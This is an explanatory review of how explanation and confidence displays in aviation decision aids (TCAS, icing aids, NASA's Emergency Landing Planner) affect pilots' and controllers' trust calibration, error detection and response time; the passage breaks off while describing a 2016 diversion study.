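# Costs and benefits of real-time explanation displays for pilots and air traffic controllers

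## What explanation displays are and how their value is measured

Pilots and air traffic controllers use decision aids, software that detects a problem or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a human. In the cockpit, an aid may call for a climb to avoid another aircraft, or propose a different airport when the planned one has closed. A controller keeps aircraft apart within one block of airspace, called a sector, and an aid may suggest a turn for one of two aircraft whose paths are about to cross. An explanation display is any on-screen information about why the aid recommends an action or how certain the recommendation is. Research papers often call this information "transparency", and the transparency level of an experimental condition is how much of it the operator sees.

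Designers hope that operators who can see the reasons for a recommendation will follow it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. But a controller can't watch the traffic while reading an explanation. Whether the explanation is worth reading depends largely on how much time the operator has.

### Time budgets

The time budget of a piece of advice is the seconds or minutes between its appearance and the last moment when acting on it still works. TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that airliners carry, gives advice with some of the shortest time budgets. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each by the speed at which the gap is closing, which gives roughly the time left to the closest point of approach. The closest point of approach usually means the smallest distance two aircraft will reach if they follow their planned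 paths, but TCAS works independently of the navigation equipment and has no data on those paths, so it projects the aircraft's present motion instead. When the time left drops below a threshold and a similar test on altitude is also met, the system issues a resolution advisory, a recommended manoeuvre (always vertical in TCAS) that keeps the two aircraft apart.

According to a booklet on version 7.1 of the system by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the advisory comes 15 seconds before the closest point of approach between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, 25 seconds before it between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 35 seconds before it above 20,000 feet. Two airliners closing at 900 knots in cruise are less than nine nautical miles apart when the advisory comes. The software assumes that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within two and a half if a further advisory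 follows. A milder alert, which only points out the other aircraft, comes 10 to 15 seconds before the advisory, and that is about the only time in which a pilot could read anything. FAA guidance reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate" the protection.

Pilots had occasionally moved the wrong way after the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", so version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced it with "Level off, level off". Pilots have only seconds to respond, and the change made the instruction plainer without adding a reason for it.

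A controller with two aircraft converging in cruise has minutes to act. According to an older FlightGlobal report on trials at the Rome control centre, a short-term conflict alert gave up to two minutes' warning, while the medium-term tool on trial there looked up to 15 minutes ahead. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, used simulator scenarios that each represented five minutes of traffic. The controller cannot spend all of that time on one pair of aircraft, because the rest of the sector still needs attention.

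In an emergency diversion, where a crew lands somewhere other than the planned destination, the time available is also measured in minutes and depends on the emergency. Fire is among the emergencies that leave the least time. SKYbrary's *Fire in the Air* cites a 2002 UK Civil Aviation Authority report, according to which a crew has on average about 17 minutes to land after the first sign of fire. The descent and approach take up most of that time, so the crew has to choose an airport in what remains. A crew diverting because of a closed runway, with plenty of fuel on board, has far more time to read an explanation.

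### What a display can add to bare advice

In a hypothetical example, an aid recommends that a controller turn one aircraft 15 degrees to the right. The display could add a confidence figure to this bare advice, such as 90%. It could also give the reason, such as that the right turn takes the aircraft behind another one. It could show the predicted outcome, a closest point of approach of seven nautical miles, or a rejected alternative, a left turn that would have led towards a third aircraft. The controller can read the confidence figure at a glance and get some idea of how closely to check the advice. The reason and the rejected turn take longer to read, but the controller can check them against the radar picture.

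The form of the information also matters, especially for confidence. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They also describe a 2013 air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, in which a graphical display of uncertainty worked better than a single probability, with or without the logic behind it. Adding projected flight paths to the graphical display did not significantly improve accuracy.

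The same report, from the US Army Research Laboratory, contains the model that many later experiments use to decide what to show. Chen and colleagues wrote it for people supervising military robots and drones, and they adapted it from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then understands them, then projects what will happen. Their three levels concern the aid:

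- Level 1 is what the aid is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what comes next: the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty around the prediction.

In the invented example, the turn belongs to level 1, the reason for it and the rejected left turn belong to level 2, and the seven miles and the 90% belong to level 3.

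An operator does not need all three. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects, and suggest that the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues go further in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a 2016 study of recommended diversion airports. They say the "why" may do harm, because the operator needs time to take it in and may decide unacceptably late. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of explainability also includes timing.

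Both remarks are hypotheses. The 2014 report presents a framework with design sketches, and Sadler and colleagues give their warning in the introduction, before any data. Still, some designers act on the same worry. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent called Mallard whose decisions controllers can replay step by step, moving along a timeline to see where two aircraft would have come too close. The designers intend this for training and later review because they think so much detail would be an unnecessary burden in routine operations. Chen's group, however, later reported gains in operators' task performance in simulations of a robot squad member and a planner for unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* brings this work together. Those are military tasks, so the results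 don't show how explanation displays would affect a pilot with 25 seconds.

### Trust calibration

The usual goal of an explanation display is to improve trust calibration, which is how well an operator's reliance on the aid matches whether the aid is right in each case. Matching overall rates is not enough, because an operator who accepts 90% of recommendations from an aid that is right 90% of the time may still be accepting every wrong one.

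So an experimenter needs to know whether each advisory was right and whether the operator accepted it. The table shows the four possible combinations, using invented numbers for an aid that issues 100 advisories, 90 of them right.

| | Advice right (90) | Advice wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Appropriate: 81 without explanations, 88 with | Over-reliance: 8 without, 9 with |
| **Operator rejects** | Under-reliance: 9 without, 2 with | Error caught: 2 without, 1 with |

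Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Error detection is noticing that a particular piece of advice is wrong before acting on it. Of 100 advisories, ten of them wrong, the operator accepts 89 without explanations and 97 with them. Explanations reduce the number of errors detected from two to one, even though they raise the number of advisories handled correctly from 83 to 89. An operator who accepted every advisory without checking would handle 90 correctly. A study that measured only acceptance or overall accuracy would therefore report a success and miss the decline in error detection.

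Chen and colleagues have a similar table with one more row, for an operator who rightly overrides wrong advice but replaces it with another wrong answer. This case matters in a cockpit because rejecting a bad airport helps only if the crew then picks a better one.

Experiments outside aviation have found a pattern similar to the constructed one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 lay people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people caught went from 40.0% to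 37.7%, a difference well within chance.

In their second manipulation, Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the separate verdicts that the AI had drawn from the photographs and from the specifications. These participants caught 35.8% of the wrong advice, against 41.9% for those who saw only the combined verdict. The whole drop came from cases where the two verdicts agreed, even though the experiment was designed so that agreement did not indicate correctness. An aviation display that lists several sources in agreement might well have the same effect, though the percentages for car buyers should not be applied to controllers. The researchers suspect that the explanations failed as a check because they described how the system had reached its answer and added no evidence about the car.

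Some evidence points the other way. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, considers when people will make the effort to use an explanation to verify advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, describe people as weighing the effort of checking against what a correct answer is worth to them. If so, professionals with lives at stake should check more than crowd workers do, but they may be unable to when they have only 15 seconds. The review cannot show which effect is stronger for professionals, because 20 of its 22 experiments used novices.

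Raees and Papangelis argue that neither trust ratings nor the rate at which people agree with an aid shows whether their reliance on it was appropriate. Chen and colleagues had already warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency, since an operator who learns that an aid is unreliable should trust it less. This limits what can be concluded from interviews and questionnaires. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from controllers who observed two types of agent in simulated exercises. The controllers found the explanations somewhat helpful, but their trust also depended on whether they could make sense of the explanations in live operations and whether the agents' actions looked professionally competent. These findings are useful to a designer but fill in none of the four cells. An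 experiment that never gives wrong advice leaves the right-hand column empty.

High accuracy can also hide the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) revisits a crowdsourced experiment in which people working with an AI beat both the people alone and the AI alone. Those people still did much worse than a rational decision-maker with the same information would have, mostly because they accepted the AI's recommendation in the wrong cases.

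### How experimenters measure the cost

Response time is the simplest measure. Westin and colleagues counted the seconds from when an advisory appeared until the controller pressed the button to execute or reject it. Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Only the four cells can show whether four extra seconds went to useful checking or to confusion, or whether a faster response means that the controller has stopped checking.

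Operators rate their own workload, either as one number (Westin and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 after each run) or through a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which has separate scales for things like mental demand and time pressure. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, because there is more to read, but thought that good graphics could offset part of the increase. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), which reports an experiment with cybersecurity analysts, is consistent with the first expectation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how the verdict would change if the inputs were different, improved accuracy but took longer and received the highest workload ratings. Plain-language explanations were the quickest to use, but novices tended to over-trust them. The delay matters less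 for security analysts than for pilots, who have to act before the closest point of approach.

Ratings depend on what operators remember and are willing to admit, which is one reason some laboratories also record brain activity. Researchers use scalp electrodes to measure electrical rhythms and calculate an index of mental effort from the strength of certain rhythms. This index is continuous and does not interrupt the task, but researchers must compare otherwise identical scenarios to separate effort spent on the explanation from effort spent on the traffic. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two because it records where operators look and for how long, including how much time they spend looking at the explanation instead of something else. However, operators may look at text without reading it.

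Experimenters can also log what the operator opens. Sadler and colleagues kept timestamped records of each request a pilot made to the planner and each airport chart the pilot opened, and used them to determine whether the pilot had verified the recommendation or explored other airports. Logs are the easiest way to find neglected explanations, meaning explanations that are available but that the operator does not open, does not read, or does not let change anything. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants had looked at the separate verdicts, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell people who ignored a visible disagreement from people who never noticed it.

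### When an explanation pays for itself

Gains in error detection and seconds of delay must be put in the same units before they can be compared. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) did this for a related problem, deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. They combined the chances of misses and false alarms with how serious each kind of error is and how often failures occur.

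*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) comes closer still. It describes work from the 1990s at NASA's Mission Control Center. Engineers there monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters and sometimes had to decide within moments whether to stop an engine burn. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry defined the value of showing a piece of information as the expected utility of the best action with it minus the expected utility of the best action without it, judging both actions by everything the computer knew. If the information doesn't change the best action, its value is zero. They also let the utility of every action depend on how long the operator takes to read, so the net value of more information can be negative.

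The same reasoning gives a break-even condition for an explanation display. Take a single advisory. With probability *q* it is wrong. The explanation raises the operator's chance of catching wrong advice by *d*, and each catch avoids a loss *L*, so the expected gain is *q·d·L*. With probability 1−*q* the advice is right, and the explanation may put the operator off it. Call the added chance of that *f* and the cost of rejecting good advice *R*. Finally there is *C*, the cost of the delay and the lost attention, which the operator pays on every advisory, right or wrong. The display is worth having when

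*q·d·L* > (1−*q*)·*f·R* + *C*

As an invented example, let *d* be 0.30, *L* 100 units, *f* 0.02 and *R* 5 units. If one advisory in 20 is wrong (*q* = 0.05), the gain is 1.5 units and the loss from wrongly rejected advice is 0.095, so the display is a net loss only if the delay loses more than 1.405 units. If one in 200 is wrong (*q* = 0.005), the gain drops to 0.15 and the loss from wrongly rejected advice is about 0.10, which leaves only about 0.05 for the delay. Making wrong advisories ten times rarer therefore cuts the allowable loss from delay by a factor of nearly 28. Below about one wrong advisory in 300, this display would be a net loss even if reading it took no time.

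The same test can be applied to the table of 100 advisories. Both *d* and *f* are negative, because explanations made the operator accept more advisories, right and wrong alike. With *L* at 100 and *R* at 5, the total loss from mistakes is 845 units without explanations (eight wrong advisories accepted, nine right ones rejected) and 910 with them. The operator makes six more correct decisions with explanations but is worse off, even before any delay is counted.

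Real values are hard to obtain. *L* depends on what safeguards remain if the operator makes a mistake. TCAS can still catch a conflict that a controller misses, but very little protects a pilot who mishandles a TCAS advisory. *d* can only be measured in experiments that include wrong advice, and those usually include a lot of it, such as the 25% in the used-car study. People who see an error every fourth time probably stay more alert than people who see one a year, so a *d* measured in the laboratory may well be too high for a mature aid. The condition also treats each advisory separately, so it leaves out anything operators learn about where the aid tends to fail from months of reading explanations. Mallard's designers hope to get this sort of benefit from review after the event.

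*C* is the difficult term because it does not grow smoothly with delay. A controller who spends 20 seconds reading with five minutes available may have to order a slightly sharper turn. Spending the same 20 seconds after a TCAS advisory at 2,000 feet would overrun the 15 seconds available by five. Delay uses a little fuel or margin until the deadline, when *C* jumps to something like the full loss *L*, and no realistic gain in error detection on a mostly reliable aid can offset that. A few slow responses can therefore do nearly all the damage even when the average response time looks harmless, so an experimenter estimating *C* has to count how many responses came too late.

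An explanation that nobody reads has *d* and *f* of zero, so it brings no gain. But *C* stays above zero while the text or chart takes up screen space that could show traffic or weather. Hiding the explanation behind a button frees the space but adds a click for those who want it. Horvitz and Barry's system for the Shuttle engineers instead kept each subsystem in a fixed place on the screen and enlarged the panel of whichever one seemed to have a problem.

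## Icing decision aids that tell pilots how confident they are

The simplest explanation display adds only a number to a piece of advice, showing how likely the advice is to be right. The human-factors researcher Nadine Sarter studied this problem with pilots flying in simulated ice. In a 2001 experiment, she and Schroeder measured how much harm wrong advice does. In a 2006 experiment, she and John McGuirl gave half the pilots a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence.

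### Wing ice and tail ice

Ice disrupts the airflow over a wing, so the wing stalls (loses much of its lift) at a higher speed than usual. Pilots learn to respond to a wing stall by pushing the nose down and adding power. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small wing at the back. The tailplane pushes downwards to balance the aircraft, so the nose drops when it stalls. According to NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing*, the pilot must then pull back, retract the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for landing) and hold or reduce thrust. Adding power usually raises the airspeed, which brings the tailplane closer to its stall. The response to either kind of stall therefore makes the other kind worse.

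The pilot has to work out from subtle cues whether the wing or the tail has stalled. AVweb's *Ice and Tail Stalls* lists the signs of a tail stall as light pitch control, difficulty pulling the yoke back, and a buffet in the control wheel but not the airframe. Looking for ice is of limited use because the pilot often can't see the tailplane, and ice on the wings can be a poor guide. AOPA's *Ice advice* explains that the tailplane collects ice faster because its leading edge is sharper, and describes a Piper Malibu with very little ice on its wings but half an inch on the tail. The plane's nose dropped when the pilot extended the flaps, and retracting them restored control. An autopilot can hide the early signs by correcting for them.

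In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by visual checks. Pilots under pressure tend to fall back on standard training. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which fewer than half of 40 newly hired airline pilots recovered from an upset caused by ice. They used the responses they had learned for ordinary stalls and steep banks, and left out the actions that icing specifically requires.

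Ice builds up over minutes, and its early effects are small. In a computer simulation by Bragg and colleagues, five minutes of icing in level cruise raised a Twin Otter's angle to the airflow by only 1.2 degrees. An aid that identifies the ice early gives the pilot some of those minutes to think. Once an aircraft stalls on approach, close to the ground, the pilot has only seconds and may not get a second attempt at recovery, so an aid that activates at the stall has to be right.

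### Status displays and command displays

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion-base simulator that reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice and four had none. The aids were right 70% of the time.

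Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than the group with no aid, and it hurt performance most when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report that pilots in this experiment stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't say which of the two displays these figures cover, or whether they include every approach, so the calculations here are only a rough guide. A correct message lowered the stall rate by about 12 percentage points and a wrong one raised it by about 59, so one wrong message cancelled the benefit of about five correct ones. At 70% accuracy, pilots with the aid would stall about 39% of the time, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the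 time to match the stall rate without it. The required accuracy may be even higher, since pilots probably follow a more accurate aid more readily and catch fewer of its mistakes.

A stall rate is also an indirect measure of over-reliance. Some pilots may have stalled because they believed a wrong message, and others because they doubted it and lost time deciding.

One possible reason wrong commands were worse than wrong status messages is that a command spares the pilot the step from diagnosis to action, which is also its main attraction. A pilot who reads "tail ice" still has to recall the matching recovery, and may notice while doing so that the buffet is in the airframe and not in the wheel. A pilot who reads an instruction to pull back can do so without that step. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. It also had no group that saw a command together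 with the diagnosis behind it, which would have been the obvious test of an explanation display.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or the pilot has more time. That rule doesn't settle which display to use for icing, because a stall on approach is urgent and the wrong recovery can be fatal.

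Wing ice and tail ice were equally common in the simulator, so a pilot who ignored the aid and always assumed wing ice would have been wrong half the time there was ice. In most real aircraft, the same assumption would usually work. According to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*, only a few types, mostly twin turboprops, are susceptible to tail stalls. In all other types, an aid that wrongly diagnosed tail ice would steer pilots away from that assumption.

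### Adding a confidence trend

Pilots who know only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell which of its messages are wrong. An interface that Bragg and colleagues sketched in 2002 had a panel for the aid's continuously updated reliability, and McGuirl and Sarter tested the idea in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, using a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a confidence trend, which Price's doctoral dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (2012), describes as a line graph of the aid's confidence in the current case and the previous four.

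Pilots who saw the confidence trend had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. According to Price, the group without the trend made about twice as many errors on the icing task and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when workload was high. The trend group more often rejected wrong advice after checking the display.

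Because the pilots received both right and wrong advice, this is good evidence of better trust calibration. The trend group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, which is slightly surprising because the experimenters had told the other group the overall figure. Perhaps a few bad approaches influenced those pilots more than the figure they heard at the start.

The experiment doesn't show whether a confidence trend would stop pilots from dismissing an aid after a false alarm because, as Price notes, the aid never produced one. The graph combined the current value with the recent history, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these the pilots used. The participants were instructors, who may be better than most pilots at recovering once they suspect that the advice is wrong.

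### How the trend helps with a single decision

A made-up example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time over 28 approaches, and a pilot who ignores it and goes by the feel of the aircraft picks the right recovery 65% of the time. A pilot who knows only the aid's overall accuracy does best by following it every time, which gives 19.6 correct responses on average.

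Now suppose that the 70% is really a mixture. In half the approaches the aid is 90% likely to be right, and in the other half it is 50% likely, and the display shows which half the pilot is in. The pilot's reasoning then goes like this:

1. Read the current confidence.
2. If it is 90%, follow the advice, because 90% beats the pilot's own 65%.
3. If it is 50%, go by the buffet and the feel of the controls, because 65% beats 50%.

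The average rises to 21.7 correct responses (12.6 from the first half and 9.1 from the second). All of the improvement comes from the low-confidence approaches, and it depends on the pilot judging those more accurately than the aid does. If turbulence disrupts the aid's sensors and also masks the buffet, the pilot's own accuracy may drop to 50% as well, and then the display brings no improvement.

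The trend can also help after the first response. Suppose the correct recovery shows no improvement in the first few seconds 40% of the time, and a wrong one 90% of the time. If the pilot follows the advice and nothing improves, advice given with 90% confidence is still 80% likely to be right, and the pilot should usually persist. Advice given with 50% confidence is now only 31% likely to be right, and the pilot should switch. A pilot who knows only the aid's overall accuracy of 70% would put the chance at 51%, or about even. This may partly explain why pilots with the trend reversed more often in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, although they would not have calculated these odds during a stall. A low line on the graph may simply have made it easier to admit that the first response was wrong.

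### What the trend costs to read

A confidence trend, like a single confidence figure, should be quicker to read than a written reason, because it is always in the same place and on the same scale, and the pilot only has to see whether it is high or low. The pilot can also look at the trend while the ice is still building up, so most of the reading is done before the stall. However, neither of Sarter's experiments compared a confidence display with a written reason, so the difference in reading time is an inference.

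Price measured how long it takes to read a confidence level. Thirty young adults saw static displays in 11 formats, including numbers, bars, pie charts and cartoon faces, and pressed a key to report whether each showed 25%, 50% or 75%. They took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds on average when this was their only task. When they also had to play a game of falling blocks, they took 1.6 to 2.0 seconds and made significantly more mistakes in eight of the 11 formats. A pie chart with the number beside it was the fastest format during the game, at 1.6 seconds.

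Pilots would probably take at least that long, because nobody in that experiment had to make a decision based on the figure, and none of the formats was a trend line. A pilot can spare two seconds while ice is accumulating, but that is a large part of the time available once the nose has dropped.

McGuirl and Sarter tried to measure how much attention the confidence display demanded by giving pilots a second task, monitoring a panel for an equipment failure that occurred once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. Price reports that the researchers took this as a sign that the display added no burden, and rightly disagrees. A task that everyone fails even without the display can't detect any extra load. The experiment therefore shows a clear benefit from the display but doesn't establish how much attention it demands.

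A later NASA simulator study, *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection*, comes somewhat closer to measuring workload. It tested 29 pilots in two groups, one of which had ICEPro, a system that showed how close the iced aircraft was to a loss of control. The pilots with ICEPro had fewer potentially hazardous upsets, and their workload was not measurably different. This is encouraging for icing displays in general, but with so few pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in workload. ICEPro also showed the state of the aircraft rather than the aid's confidence in its own advice, so it is more like a status display.

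### When confidence does not track accuracy

McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", so the pilots in their experiment had a reliable confidence figure. A real icing aid may not be able to provide one.

In the example with 28 approaches, suppose the display still shows 90% half the time and 50% the other half, but the aid is right 70% of the time in both cases. A pilot who trusts the display abandons the aid in the 14 approaches where it shows 50%, even though the aid is more accurate than the pilot's own judgment. The average falls to 18.9 correct responses, below the 19.6 from always following the aid. An uninformative confidence display is therefore worse than none if pilots act on it. High confidence in a wrong diagnosis is the most dangerous case, because it discourages the pilot from making the check that would reveal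 the mistake.

Bragg and colleagues developed a neural network for their icing system that estimated how badly ice was degrading the aircraft from sensor readings such as speed, angle to the airflow and the forces on the control surfaces. In simulated flights, its error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31% of the time. But the researchers found that this result depended mainly on an accurate model of the control-surface forces, and warned that such accuracy may not be available in practice. A second version without those measurements still made few large errors. However, ice formed on the wing and tail together in those simulations, so the results don't show how well the network would distinguish wing ice from tail ice, and a pilot needs to know which it is to choose a recovery.

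Long atmospheric waves can push an aircraft down in a way that resembles the loss of performance from ice, and Bragg and colleagues wanted more research on them. A network trained on few examples of these waves may well report ice with high confidence when there is none.

Price's second experiment broke the link between an aid's displayed confidence and its accuracy for some of the choices. One hundred young adults chose prescription drug plans from a table of 15, with 45 seconds for each choice and an aid that recommended one. The displayed confidence matched how often the aid was right in one block of 30 choices, while in the other block the aid was right 67% of the time whatever the display showed. One group saw no confidence display. The type of display did not affect people's trust in the aid, measured by either their ratings or their behaviour, and the groups with a display did no better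 than the group without one.

Price suspected that participants weren't using the confidence information. Choosing an insurance plan has little in common with recovering from a stall, and these participants were not experts. Pilots can also feel within seconds whether a recovery is working, which gives them a check on the aid that people choosing insurance lack. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any confidence figure will improve decisions just because one did for 30 instructor pilots.

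In *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions*, Parmar (2020) varied the accuracy of a weather-avoidance aid. The aid showed a weather radar image with the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Participants judged routes better with the probability than with the radar image alone, and they improved further as the estimates became more accurate. One version was as accurate as forecasters could already achieve. The probability was the advice itself rather than a measure of confidence in that advice, and participants did not have to act within seconds to avoid a stall, but the result supports the view that the value of such a figure depends on its accuracy.

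In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people must keep adjusting their trust in a system when its performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. Both can happen with an icing aid, since its sensors can degrade in flight and its diagnosis can contradict what the pilot feels.

Before an icing aid enters service, a designer would need something like 100 cases with known outcomes to check whether advice marked 90% is right 90% of the time rather than 80%. Tail stalls in service are far too rare to provide that many, so most of the cases would have to come from simulators, which include only the kinds of ice and turbulence that the designers thought of.

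## Reasons for a recommended airport in emergency diversions

A crew choosing a diversion airport, unlike a pilot in a stall, usually has time to read a sentence or two about why an aid ranks one runway above another. NASA built an aid that gives such explanations, and two studies from 2014 and 2016 examined how they affected pilots. A research group in Munich later interviewed pilots who did not want to judge an aid's reliability during an emergency, and in 2024 the group published an experiment on an alternative.

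### How NASA's planner scores an airport

The Emergency Landing Planner helps a crew choose a runway after damage or a failure. Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, describe how it works:

1. The software scatters 1,000 points through the airspace and joins each to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives about 100,000 short path segments.
2. A risk model estimates the chance of flying each segment successfully. It takes account of storms on the way, cloud, visibility and wind at the airport, the runway's length, width and condition, the people living under the approach, and what the damaged aircraft can still do. An aircraft that can barely bank to the right scores badly on a route with sharp right turns.
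3. A search algorithm joins the segments into routes and ranks the runways from lowest to highest risk, all in under six seconds.

The crew sees the list on the small keypad displays beside the throttles, five runways to a page. Short codes under each runway show its main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling, and serve as a very brief explanation display.

In 2010 the team had five airline crews fly a full-motion simulator with the planner and with a plain list of nearby airports. The planner made no measurable difference in mild weather, when a large airport nearby was usually the obvious choice. In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few very hard cases, they needed more than 20 minutes with the plain list and four to five minutes with the planner. With a fire on board, a saving of that size could decide the outcome. This result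 comes from only a handful of runs, though, and the crews became familiar with the scenarios during the trial. The saving also came mainly from the ranking, and the trial didn't vary the explanation.

Many pilots in that trial preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind, and those who chose badly because of this preference tended to crash. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, suspected that these pilots would have chosen differently if the display had shown how risky their choice was. They therefore wrote the planner's risk estimate as a sentence giving the chance of completing the approach and landing under current conditions. A figure of 34% is the chance of success on the first attempt. It does not imply a 66% chance of crashing, because a pilot can break off an approach and try again.

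The planner's successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, uses the same algorithm and is meant for a ground operator who supports several aircraft flying with reduced crews. It evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft and recommends the one with the lowest risk.

Both studies compared three transparency levels. Pilots saw the airport data alone, with the probability of success, or with both that probability and written reasons for it. As a simplified example, suppose a diversion has a 98% chance of going well en route, 80% on the approach and 70% on the runway, where there is a strong crosswind. If the three stages are independent, the overall probability is 55%. A pilot who sees only the 55% can't tell which stage is the riskiest. The written reasons identify the crosswind as the main risk, so the pilot can check it against the reported wind.

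### The first study, on slides

Ho, Koltai and Johnson had 12 commercial pilots click through slides at a desk, with no time limit. In each of six scenarios around Denver, the pilots rated the safety of five possible diversions and ranked them from best to worst. The slides listed the diversions in random order so that the order would not reveal the planner's ranking. The three wrote their report for Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who published the work with them and others in 2016.

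Trust ratings on a questionnaire rose with the transparency level (F(2,22) = 4.92, p < 0.05), but in pairwise comparisons only the lowest and highest levels differed significantly. All 12 pilots preferred the version with written reasons, and one said "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". Rated workload was lowest with the probability alone, though the differences were not significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots may have relied on that number and put less effort into the rest.

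The pilots' safety ratings also moved closer to the planner's. This is to be expected, because the slides with the probability used a colour to show the planner's rating, and the pilots gave their ratings on the same five-step scale. The closer match is therefore weak evidence that the pilots judged the airports any better.

The planner lacked a key fact in three of the six scenarios, which are the more useful part of the study. In one, the pilots knew that a passenger had a medical emergency, but the planner did not have this information. Its ranking was therefore a poor guide to the best airport, and a well-calibrated pilot should have disagreed with it. The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

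| Agreement between pilots' rankings and... | Data only | Plus probability | Plus written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| the planner's, when it had the same facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| the planner's, when it lacked a key fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| the pilots' own consensus, when the planner lacked a key fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

In the first row, the probability brought the pilots closer to a sound ranking, and the written reasons had no further effect. More worryingly, in the other two rows the written reasons moved the pilots towards a ranking that ignored the key fact and away from what pilots as a group thought best. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing and caused over-trust.

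The data are too thin to settle whether the written reasons lead to over-reliance. Neither of the changes in the lower rows was statistically significant, and 72 rankings spread over six combinations leave only about a dozen for each figure. The researchers also built the consensus from the same pilots' rankings, so it isn't an independent standard of the right answer. Still, only this one of the two NASA studies included unsuitable advice, and its limited evidence on the written reasons points towards over-reliance.

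### Six aircraft to divert at once

In 2016, Sadler and colleagues moved to a realistic simulation with time pressure. Twelve airline pilots, 11 of them with more than 10,000 flying hours, acted as the ground operator. In each of six scenarios they had to find airports for six aircraft, so each pilot made 36 decisions, 12 at each transparency level.

Each scenario had six aircraft. Three were low-risk, with an 80–100% chance of landing on the first attempt at the best available runway, and three were high-risk, with a 40–65% chance. At the lowest transparency level, pilots saw the recommended runway and some basic facts about it. The middle level added the success probability, and the highest level added the reasons. At every level, pilots could open menus to see the weather reports and approach charts that the planner had used, and could ask it to evaluate other airports. At the two higher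 levels, these evaluations included probabilities.

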